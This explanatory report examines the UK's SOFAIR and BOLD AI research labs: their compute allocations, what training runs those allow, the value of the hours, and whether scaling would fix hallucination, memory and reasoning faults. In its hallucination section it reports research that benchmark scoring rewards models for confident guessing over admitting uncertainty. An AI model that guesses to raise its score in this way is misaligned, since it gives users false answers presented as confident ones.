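Some of the press confused the two projects. Blackman, in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, placed the hardware plan's machine at the University of Edinburgh. The mistake is understandable, since both projects involve £750m and were in the news in June. But Hazell calls the Edinburgh money "a second, separate £750m", and DSIT also treats the Edinburgh service as a complement to the AIRR. Only the AIRR machine would add to the pool of computing hours that SOFAIR and BOLD draw on.

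Some or all of the AIRR machine's £750 million may come from funding that ministers had already promised. The government called the money new, but DSIT described the project as continuing the expansion of the AIRR, for which ministers had promised over £1 billion in 2025.

### What each lab receives

UKRI offered 3 million GPU hours with the first 18-month grant, the same rate as the 2 million a year it offered for the programme as a whole. Over six years, this comes to 12 million hours.

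UKRI's call described the 2 million hours as a guarantee in one place but as the "equivalent of up to 2 million" in another. It did not explain how UKRI would convert hours on one kind of chip into hours on another.

UKRI wrote this offer for a single lab. When ministers announced two, they promised computing "worth tens of millions of pounds" but did not specify each lab's share. According to ELLIS's notice for the BOLD fellowships, BOLD gets 3 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, all that the March call offered for the first phase. EPSRC therefore seems to have given each lab that amount instead of splitting it, just as it kept each lab's first-phase funding at about £8 million. SOFAIR does not appear to have published its own figure.

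A year has 8,760 hours, so 2 million GPU hours equal about 228 GPUs running nonstop for a year. That is 4.2% of Isambard-AI's GPUs, or 8.4% for both labs together if their allocations are the same. The labs' share of the time users actually get will be a little higher, because no supercomputer runs at full capacity all year.

BOLD's notice also mentions "scaling toward 5,000 H100-equivalent", meaning the power of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, whose GPUs are similar to Isambard-AI's. Running that many for a year would take about 44 million GPU hours, or 22 times the annual allocation. The AIRR could provide this only by giving BOLD almost all of Isambard-AI, so BOLD must be counting on other sources, including the companies that have offered it computing.

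The labs may also outlast the machine they are using. Isambard's published grant terms cover its operation until December 2029, with a possible one-year extension, while the labs' six years run until 2032. They would then need hours on Zenith, the planned AIRR machine or a successor. Ordinary research code should be fairly easy to move, since the University of Cambridge advises that programs written for Nvidia chips in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, generally run unchanged on Zenith. Researchers who have written their own low-level code for Nvidia hardware would probably have more work to do.

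### How large a model could a lab train?

Suppose a lab spent a whole year's hours on one training run. The GPU in each Isambard-AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. A well-run job might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, because the GPUs spend some of their time waiting for data. The total would be:

2,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations = 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

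Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The European Union's AI Act provides a lower benchmark. Kumar and Manning explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that the Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a group that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

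| Computing | Operations |
|---|---|
| One lab's hours for a year | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| One lab's hours for the first 18 months | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| One lab's hours for all six years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ |

Kaplan's upper limit is about 35 times one lab's annual allocation, so the gap for any particular Claude model could be much smaller. But a lab could not realistically put all its hours into one run, because it would need some for preliminary experiments, failed attempts and testing.

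Even if all of Isambard-AI ran a single job for a year, it would fall short of 10²⁶ operations. Isambard-AI is small by commercial standards. Broadcom shipped AI chips with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). That is more than 350 times Isambard-AI's capacity.

The 40% figure is also optimistic for the kind of research the labs plan. Chip makers and programmers have spent years making standard models run efficiently, and a new design may run inefficiently on the same GPU until someone writes better software for it. At 10% efficiency, the annual allocation would provide only 7 × 10²³ operations.

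### What research fits in the budget

For a language model of the usual design, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training text. Another common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. With those two rules and the 40% efficiency assumed above, a year's allocation would cover the following:

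| Parameters | Tokens | GPU hours per run | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 83 | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 4,100 | 490 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 408,000 | Almost 5 |
| 155 billion | 3.1 trillion | 2 million | 1 |

Developers now often train small models on far more text than this, because a smaller model takes less computing power to run once trained. A lab that did the same would get fewer training runs.

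The allocation suits research that compares many ideas at a small scale and then tests the best ones on larger models. A lab could use less than 5% of its hours to train several hundred 1-billion-parameter models and compare a new method with a standard one. It could then repeat the comparison at 7 billion parameters and perhaps once or twice at 70 billion. It could not test the method at the size of the largest commercial models, so a company or another funder would have to do that.

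A lab could also start from someone else's model. The British company Cosine is extending an existing model to make one specialised in programming, with a budget of 500,000 GPU hours, according to Blackman. Either lab could run four projects of that size a year. Starting from an existing model would be less useful for testing a new architecture (the basic design of a model), which usually requires training from scratch.

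BOLD's 80 or so researchers also have to share its allocation. An equal split would give each of them about 25,000 GPU hours a year, enough to run three GPUs constantly. That is plenty for everyday experiments, but any large run would use up many people's shares. It would also need many GPUs at once. Using the full 2 million hours in six weeks, for example, would take about 2,000 GPUs, more than a third of Isambard-AI.

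### Is it worth "tens of millions of pounds"?

In June, the UK government gave the winners of a programming competition 160,000 GPU hours on the AIRR. *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (UK government, 2026) values those hours at over £500,000, which is about £3.10 an hour. At that rate, 2 million hours a year are worth around £6 million, and 12 million hours over six years are worth around £37.5 million.

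"Tens of millions of pounds" is therefore a fair description of the computing one lab would receive over six years. It would still be fair at a much lower price, since 12 million hours are worth more than £20 million at anything above about £1.70 an hour. If both labs have the full allocation, their computing is worth £75 million in total at the government's price, which is more than the £60 million they can receive in cash. In that case, funding two labs instead of one would have cut each lab's maximum grant by a quarter without affecting its computing.

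The computing time costs the taxpayer less than its market value. If the £225 million for Isambard-AI is spread over five years of continuous use, each GPU hour costs about 94p, or £11 million for 12 million hours. Any running costs outside the £225 million would raise these figures. Most of the burden falls on other researchers, who cannot use the hours set aside for the labs.

### How other users get time

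Most AIRR users have to apply for a fixed number of hours over a few months. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* sets out the three general routes. Sovereign AI, the government's programme for British AI companies, runs another for startups.

| Route | Who it is for | GPU hours | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3 months |
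| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | Up to 3 months |
| AI Open Access | Projects in priority areas of science | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |
| Sovereign AI | Selected startups | Up to 1 million | – |
| March offer to the new lab | Competition winner | 2 million a year | 6 years, subject to review |

Staff quickly check Gateway applications and allocate the available hours every two weeks. The larger AI Open Access awards are more competitive. In the 2026 round, successful projects were to share about 8 million hours on Isambard-AI, according to the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026). Applicants reviewed up to five of one another's proposals, and anyone who missed the reviewing deadline became ineligible for an award. UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers. The top tier had priority and the middle tier could receive any remaining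 hours, with a partial lottery to choose between proposals where necessary.

SOFAIR and BOLD each get annual hours equal to a quarter of that 8-million-hour pool, and neither has to reapply every year or fit its work to the government's scientific priorities. This freedom helps with research on AI methods, which may have no immediate use in fields such as fusion or medicine.

Demand for the remaining time is high. Startups applied for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI's total capacity is at most 48 million GPU hours a year. Applicants may have asked for more than they needed because the hours are free. The government responded to the demand by doubling the startups' share.

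### The government's right to reschedule

Under UKRI's call, the government can give other work priority over the labs' work on the AIRR, for instance during a national crisis or for big research projects that would benefit the public. If this disrupts a lab's plans, UKRI promises to notify the lab in advance and help it reschedule.

The condition is reasonable for a national facility, and AI Open Access users accept a similar one, which lets UKRI and the business ministry pause their access for high-priority projects and urgent national requirements. The labs' condition is broad, though. Few people would object to giving way in a pandemic, but the call's other example, "large-scale research for public benefit", could describe many projects, possibly including those of the startups the government is backing. The call set no minimum notice and no limit on how long a disruption could last.

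A short pause would do little harm to most experiments, because researchers can save a partly trained model and continue later. A long pause would be more serious, particularly in the first phase, when BOLD's fellows have contracts of only 12 months. UKRI offered to reschedule lost time but did not promise to extend contracts.

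## Which faults in current AI is the programme meant to fix, and would scaling fix them anyway?

When the government announced the lab, it named hallucination, unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning as the faults to fix. All three are usually less severe in larger models, but scaling alone probably won't remove any of them. UKRI was therefore broadly right to tell bidders that the next advances "will not simply emerge from scaling models". Companies produced many of the recent advances, however, so it is much less clear that they have left this work to universities.

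The UK government did not say how often these faults occur or how much it expected the lab to reduce them, so there is no official baseline for judging progress.

### Hallucination

A language model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Pretraining, the first stage of training, leaves gaps in what a model has learned, and the usual tests then reward the model for filling them with guesses.

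During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. This works well for spelling, which follows recurring patterns. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can reliably get it right only if the date was in its training text, and one appearance may not be enough. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

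The proof compares producing true statements with recognising them. Anyone can turn a language model into a true-or-false classifier by labelling a statement true when the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that rarely produced false statements would make a good classifier. Where no good classifier is possible, the model must therefore produce errors. The simplest version of the result is:

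error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of true and false statements the model might plausibly produce. For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, measures a kind of error in the model's probabilities and is normally small after pretraining. If a classifier did no better than a coin toss, its misclassification rate would be one half, and nearly everything the model produced on that subject would be false.

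A model that always answered "I don't know" or only repeated accurate text would not hallucinate, but it would not be much use. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a statement counts as a fact only if it belongs to the body of documents that the training text comes from. A correct scientific discovery that nobody had written down would therefore count as a hallucination. AI for research has to produce new statements, so developers need to reduce the false ones without losing the unfamiliar ones.

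After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because most of the tests on which developers compete give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can reliably answer 70 of the 100 questions on a test, and its best guess on each of the other 30 has a 20% chance of being right.

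| Response to the 30 hard questions | Correct | Wrong | Usual score | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 76 | 24 | 76 | 52 |
| "I don't know" | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Under the usual scoring, guessing gains six points and produces 24 false answers. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, guessing loses 18 points. If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. Without a penalty, any guess is worth making, even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

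A single hallucination rate can also mislead. In this example, the same model with the same gaps gives 24 false answers or none, depending on how its developer trained it to respond when uncertain.

Scaling would help fill gaps in a model's knowledge, because a larger model trained on more text retains more facts. A web search can supply many of the rest. But some facts will always be rare or missing, and the main tests would still reward a larger model for guessing. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how those tests are scored, which requires neither a larger model nor a new kind of model.

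AI companies already study hallucination, and three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. But companies have a reason to move slowly on the remedy, because a model that expresses uncertainty can fall in the rankings. A university lab with no product to rank is better placed to design fairer tests, although it would still have to persuade the companies to use them.

### Memory

The government referred to "short memory" in one place in its announcement and "unreliable memory" in another. These phrases roughly match two limits in current models: how much text a model can use at once, and whether it learns anything lasting from that text.

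The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. This text includes the user's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own answer. Chatbots that seem to remember earlier conversations usually save notes or search old messages, then copy the relevant parts into the window. If the search misses something important, the model answers without it.

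Long windows require a lot of computation because the transformer, the standard design for language models, relies on a mechanism called attention. In its basic form, attention compares each token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and a text 1,000 times longer needs about 500 billion, a million times as many. Engineers have found ways to reduce this computation, and windows grew from about 4,000 tokens in the first version of ChatGPT to a million or more in some commercial models by 2025. A long window does not guarantee good memory, because a model can still overlook a relevant sentence in the middle of a long document.

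The other limit comes from separating training from use. Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it. A conversation changes the contents of the context window but not the weights, so a model that a user corrects on Monday can make the same mistake on Tuesday unless other software has saved the correction.

Continuing to train the model to store new facts can damage others it has already learned, because the same weights contribute to many different answers. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, cited by Kalai and colleagues, simple further training on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. A company would also have to retest a model that kept changing, and prevent one customer's private information from reaching another.

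More computing power allows longer context windows, so scaling can do a lot to fix short memory. It does much less for lasting learning, because making a model larger doesn't let it update its weights after training. Of the faults on the government's list, the lack of lasting learning probably suits a fundamental research programme best. BOLD, which studies how AI systems learn, seems the more likely of the two labs to work on it. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to solve it, since an assistant that gradually learned a customer's business would be worth far more than one that had to reload its notes for each session.

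### Unpredictable reasoning

A model can give different answers to the same question, or to two questions that mean the same thing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. Meta's chatbot and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The tests date from around May 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models' error rates, but the causes of the errors still apply.

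One cause is chance. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If "2" has a probability of 60% and "3" has 40%, both answers will appear. Always choosing the likelier token would remove this variation, but if "2" is wrong, the answer would then be wrong every time.

Another cause is wording. A model receives text as tokens, which often contain several letters, so it cannot count letters directly. Rephrasing a question changes the tokens and therefore the whole calculation. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text but does not directly require the same answer to equivalent questions.

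Small error rates add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Modest improvements from scaling can therefore make a large practical difference, though some errors remain.

The companies have responded mainly with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For example, a reasoning model can spell out "DEEPSEEK" one letter at a time and check its count. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and software strengthens whatever led to good results.

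These models have become very good at mathematics, and AI systems solved some famous open problems during 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says its own groundbreaking results began with a particular recent model. It is no longer plausible that current designs cannot do long, original reasoning.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because people or proof-checking software can test each line of a proof. A system that finds a valid proof in one attempt out of ten has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one in 50 independent attempts, and the checker rejects the failures. The system's unpredictability uses more computing time but does little harm. The same success rate would be useless for medical advice if the patient could not identify the good answer. Checkable problems also make reinforcement learning easier,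 since software can check which attempts to reward.

The proofs are therefore strong evidence of the best AI can do, but much weaker evidence of its consistency. Automated tests catch many programming mistakes but not all, so programming is an intermediate case. The fault is most serious where checking an answer is slow, expensive or impossible, as in many decisions about policy or a patient's treatment. Companies work intensively on reasoning in general, so a university lab would have more room to contribute on these problems.

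### Has progress come from scale or from better methods?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better designs and training methods that let developers reach the same result with less computing power. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made much the same argument. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, but still considers computing power an important foundation for AI research and development, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

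Anthropic supports this with the modest training budgets of most of its 2026 models. Those budgets include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One reply points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

Comparisons between models with similar pretraining are more direct evidence. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. It does not include the effects of reinforcement learning. Anthropic compared several models' losses with their scores on its own index of capabilities, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report these results:

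| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | Similar to o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, and much of its 22-point lead over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. Comparing o3 with GPT-4.5 is a better test of UKRI's premise, because GPT-4.5 was a larger model with better pretraining and still scored 12 points lower than o3. The tests used different settings, so small gaps may not mean much. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, and developers can scale it up.

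OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), puts more weight on pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov finds that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capabilities improved about half as fast as they did among the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this also applies to the leading companies' private models, but the result suggests that both pretraining and what comes after it matter a great deal.

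### How fast do methods improve?

The best-known recent estimate is about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as follows:

C = k log F + b

The number k measures the benefit of extra computing, and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained the models within each generation in the same way. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Developers therefore needed about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9).

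This figure is very uncertain. The first two Llama generations give estimates of five and four times a year, while the third gives 20. The full range runs from one, meaning no improvement in methods, to 50. Ho and colleagues also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of computing at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

The pace of progress may also change suddenly when a new method arrives. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best capability score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models. In the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so by a similar amount in late 2025. On this account, the same method reached the two companies at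 different times, which would support the government's hope that a single idea can change the whole field, although in this case companies developed the idea.

### Do better methods help only at large scale?

Better methods help at small scale too, but some of the most important ones help much more at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that methods had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed.

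Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing. They also saved less in combination than their separate results implied. Multiplying their individual gains gives a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the earlier standard design, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested themselves.

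The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computing, from 7.9 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a more demanding one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave an early transformer an advantage of 352 times. A better balance between model size and training text multiplied the gain by another 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain the researchers could account for.

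The study concludes that large developers have gained more from new methods than small ones. A method could perform worse than the standard one in small experiments but better in large ones, so a small lab might abandon a good idea. SOFAIR and BOLD face this risk, but it is not decisive, because one lab's allocation for a year is more than 200 times the 2023 budget in the study.

The study's own models had at most 29 million parameters, so its large-scale figures are extrapolated far beyond what it tested. A better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, so it does not establish how much recent progress depends on scale.

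Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that companies' more recent measurements are probably less affected by this problem. A company can compare this year's methods with last year's, when its training budget was only somewhat smaller. In Davidson's invented example, a company triples its computing and measures a gain of about 3 times, when it would have measured 2.5 times with computing held constant. The distortion is much larger over a decade in which budgets grow thousands of times.

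Gundlach and colleagues also found that the switch from LSTM to transformer designs accounted for 72% of the gain they could measure, again on a logarithmic scale. They suggest that future progress may depend more on new designs than on small refinements. The British programme's search for a new design is therefore a reasonable use of public money, provided the labs test promising ideas at more than one scale.

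### What changed in 2026?

OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster after February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

The sudden acceleration has several possible explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so its progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI then fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research all at once and trained larger models. If so, the acceleration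 is partly OpenAI catching up and may not last.

Measurement could also explain some of the acceleration. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Radar Digital reports that METR's range for the acceleration is four to ten times, and that measures of capability did not speed up to match. Loss on OpenAI's code also does not directly measure hallucination, memory or consistency, so none of these has necessarily improved seven times as fast.

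The finding does not separate the effect of scale from that of better methods, since OpenAI probably improved both. It matters to the British labs mainly because the standard they have to beat is rising. A university team could spend two years showing that its design outperforms the transformers of 2026, while companies improve their own transformers by more than that margin. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks there could be a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

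### Do companies neglect these faults?

Companies already work on all three faults. They study hallucination, sell longer context windows and compete to build better reasoning models. They also have far more money for experiments than the lab. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The government's list therefore does little to help the lab meet UKRI's requirement that it avoid duplicating what commercial labs emphasise.

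The companies are more likely to neglect particular approaches. A company that has built its software, chips and staff around the transformer has more reason to improve it than to replace it, particularly if a replacement would perform worse for the first few years. Quick, clear measures of success have helped companies advance in mathematics and programming, but there are no such measures for lasting learning or for reliable answers to questions that nobody can easily check.

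Universities have made important contributions to this field. Academic researchers in Germany and Switzerland developed the LSTM, though the transformer came mainly from Google. More recently, researchers at Stanford University led the development of FlashAttention, which runs attention faster on existing chips. Companies adopted it widely, and developing it did not require training a frontier model.

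The labs may be able to differ most from companies by publishing their work. Kaplan acknowledges that AI companies "rarely share" data like the loss figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have just released. Even if a company has already solved part of one of these problems and kept its method secret, a British lab that published its own solution would make it available to everyone else.

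## What will the UCL-led SOFAIR Lab work on?

SOFAIR will look for new AI model designs that run on widely available hardware. It is also developing its own general-purpose model to test them on. The partner universities have described these aims only in broad terms, so existing research, including earlier papers by the lab's members, is the best guide to what the work might involve.

### The people

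David Barber, the lab's director, studied mathematics at Cambridge and earned a PhD in theoretical physics at Edinburgh, according to MIT Technology Review's *David Barber*. He directs UCL's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and co-founded two startups, re:infer and Humanloop.

Barber also directs the Gen AI Hub, a research network that EPSRC has funded since 2024. Many of its members have joined SOFAIR. Niven reports in *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible* that Barber says their experience at the Hub greatly improved the bid. This supports Grainger's point that short deadlines favour teams that have worked together before.

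The universities have named these researchers:

| Researcher | University | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| David Barber | UCL | Probabilistic modelling and reasoning |
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | Uncertainty in neural networks |
| Mark van der Wilk | Oxford | Probabilistic methods for designing neural networks |
| Michael Bronstein | Oxford | Neural networks for structured data, such as molecules |
| Michael Wooldridge | Oxford | Systems of several interacting AI agents |
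| Mirella Lapata | Edinburgh | Language understanding and generation |

The announcements from UKRI, Oxford and Edinburgh do not name anyone from Cambridge. Three of the six researchers listed work on probabilistic methods, but none is best known for making models run quickly on cheap hardware. That expertise may have to come from colleagues or new staff.

### How attention works

SOFAIR aims to move beyond the few architectures that most AI models share, according to the University of Edinburgh. The main one is the transformer, which represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of similar layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has at least 12 layers. In each layer, attention updates a token's numbers using information from the tokens before it.

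In the sentence "The bottle fell off the shelf and it smashed", for example, the model has to connect "it" with "bottle". For each token it calculates a query (what the token is looking for), a key (what the token can be matched on) and a value (the information it passes on). The model compares the query for "it" with each available key, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 100%, and takes a weighted average of the values:

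attention(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from becoming too large. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If "bottle", "shelf" and "fell" were the only words scored, and their scores were 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, so one can capture short-range grammar while another captures the wider meaning.

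The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples them. In short texts, they are a small share of the model's computation. Most of the rest grows only in proportion to length, so that share rises as the text gets longer. In a typical 7-billion-parameter transformer, which has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, attention takes as much computation as the rest of the model only once a token has about 27,000 others before it. A form of attention that needs less computation would therefore save very little on an email but a lot on a long legal file.

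Memory is often a tighter limit on a small computer. While writing an answer, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it does not recalculate them. In the same 7-billion-parameter design, these keys and values take up about half a megabyte per token, or 52 GB for 100,000 tokens. Many newer models reduce this to a quarter or less by sharing keys and values within each layer.

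### What are the alternatives?

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read a text one token at a time and kept a fixed-size summary of it. They were slow to train because each step depended on the previous one. Transformers can process all the tokens in a training passage at once, which *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) identifies as their main practical advantage. Newer alternatives try to combine this fast training with a fixed-size memory.

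Linear attention removes the softmax. The model can then add each token's key and value to a running total, S, instead of storing them separately. In its simplest form:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ

outputₜ = qₜSₜ

Because S stays the same size, each token takes the same amount of computation, and the total grows in proportion to the length of the text. In the 7-billion-parameter example, the running totals would take up about 34 MB in all, as much memory as ordinary attention uses for 64 tokens.

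State-space models use a similar update:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

yₜ = Chₜ

The memory is h, the new input is x and the output is y. A controls how quickly old information fades, B controls what enters the memory and C controls what the model reads from it. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, these settings vary with the input, so the model can retain a name and discard a filler word. The two families are mathematically similar enough that *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025), a project on using AI to design language models, used the later Mamba2 to represent both.

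A transformer can retrieve a phone number from 50 pages earlier because it keeps every token, whereas a state-space model has a fixed-size memory and may have overwritten the number. Researchers at Harvard found in 2024 that transformers were better than state-space models at copying from a given text. Hybrid models therefore keep some ordinary attention layers for exact recall.

Companies are already trying these ideas. IBM and Alibaba both released hybrid models in 2025. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used linear attention in most layers of one model but returned to ordinary attention in the next because it found the more efficient methods weaker at complex reasoning. SOFAIR would therefore need to do more than adopt one of the many known alternatives. *Language Modeling by Language Models* includes a library of 297 existing designs.

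SOFAIR does not appear to have said which alternatives it will pursue. The University of Oxford mentions architectures partly inspired by how the human brain combines different kinds of thinking. This may explain why the lab includes neuroscientists, but the description is too vague to compare with existing designs.

### Can a laptop run the model?

A model's weights have to fit in a computer's memory. The space they need is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used for each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes:

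| Precision | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| 8 bits | 7 GB | 70 GB |
| 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 35 GB |

A laptop with 16 GB of memory would struggle with the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight, because the operating system and other programs need memory too. Quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely, lets the model fit easily at 4 bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the software usually divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. With the scales included, the model takes up about 4 GB. The loss of accuracy is often small at 4 bits but tends to grow quickly below that.

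Precision also affects speed, because a computer running an ordinary model must read all the model's weights to produce each token. A laptop that can read 100 GB a second could produce at most about seven tokens a second at 16 bits per weight and 29 at 4 bits.

Replacing attention does not by itself make a model's weights smaller. To let a laptop do more, SOFAIR needs a design that achieves more with each parameter, works better at low precision or uses less memory on long texts. The alternatives to attention directly provide only the last of these.

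Laptops could already run useful models before SOFAIR existed. Google released Gemma 3 in 2025 in sizes from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and all but the smallest accepted images as well as text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from the same year, can run in 16 GB of memory. The number of open-weight models that organisations can run on their own machines is still growing, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*. Running on ordinary hardware would therefore be a small achievement unless SOFAIR's models were also more accurate, more reliable or cheaper to run than the best free models of the same size.

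In *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*, the government said it wanted technology that could run on "ordinary consumer computers". SES, a consortium of universities, says in *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research* that the researchers also want AI to be more affordable to develop. That is much harder, because standard training needs around 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights and the numbers used to adjust them. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 112 GB, before counting the memory for the training text.

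### Measuring uncertainty

Barber has complained that current systems give inaccurate answers and often share similar architectures. A new architecture would not remove the inaccuracy by itself, because Kalai and colleagues' statistical argument about hallucination does not depend on the transformer. A reliable measure of uncertainty, which would let the system look up an uncertain answer or decline to give one, could help more.

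Ordinary training produces one set of weights. Bayesian methods consider many possible sets, give more influence to those that are more plausible given the training data, and average their predictions:

p(answer | question, data) = Σ p(answer | question, weights) × p(weights | data)

Suppose ten models estimate the chance that a treatment will work. If all ten estimates are 50%, their agreement suggests that the outcome is hard to predict. If five are 95% and five are 5%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the models lack information and that more data might settle the question. A single model's estimate of 50% would not distinguish these cases.

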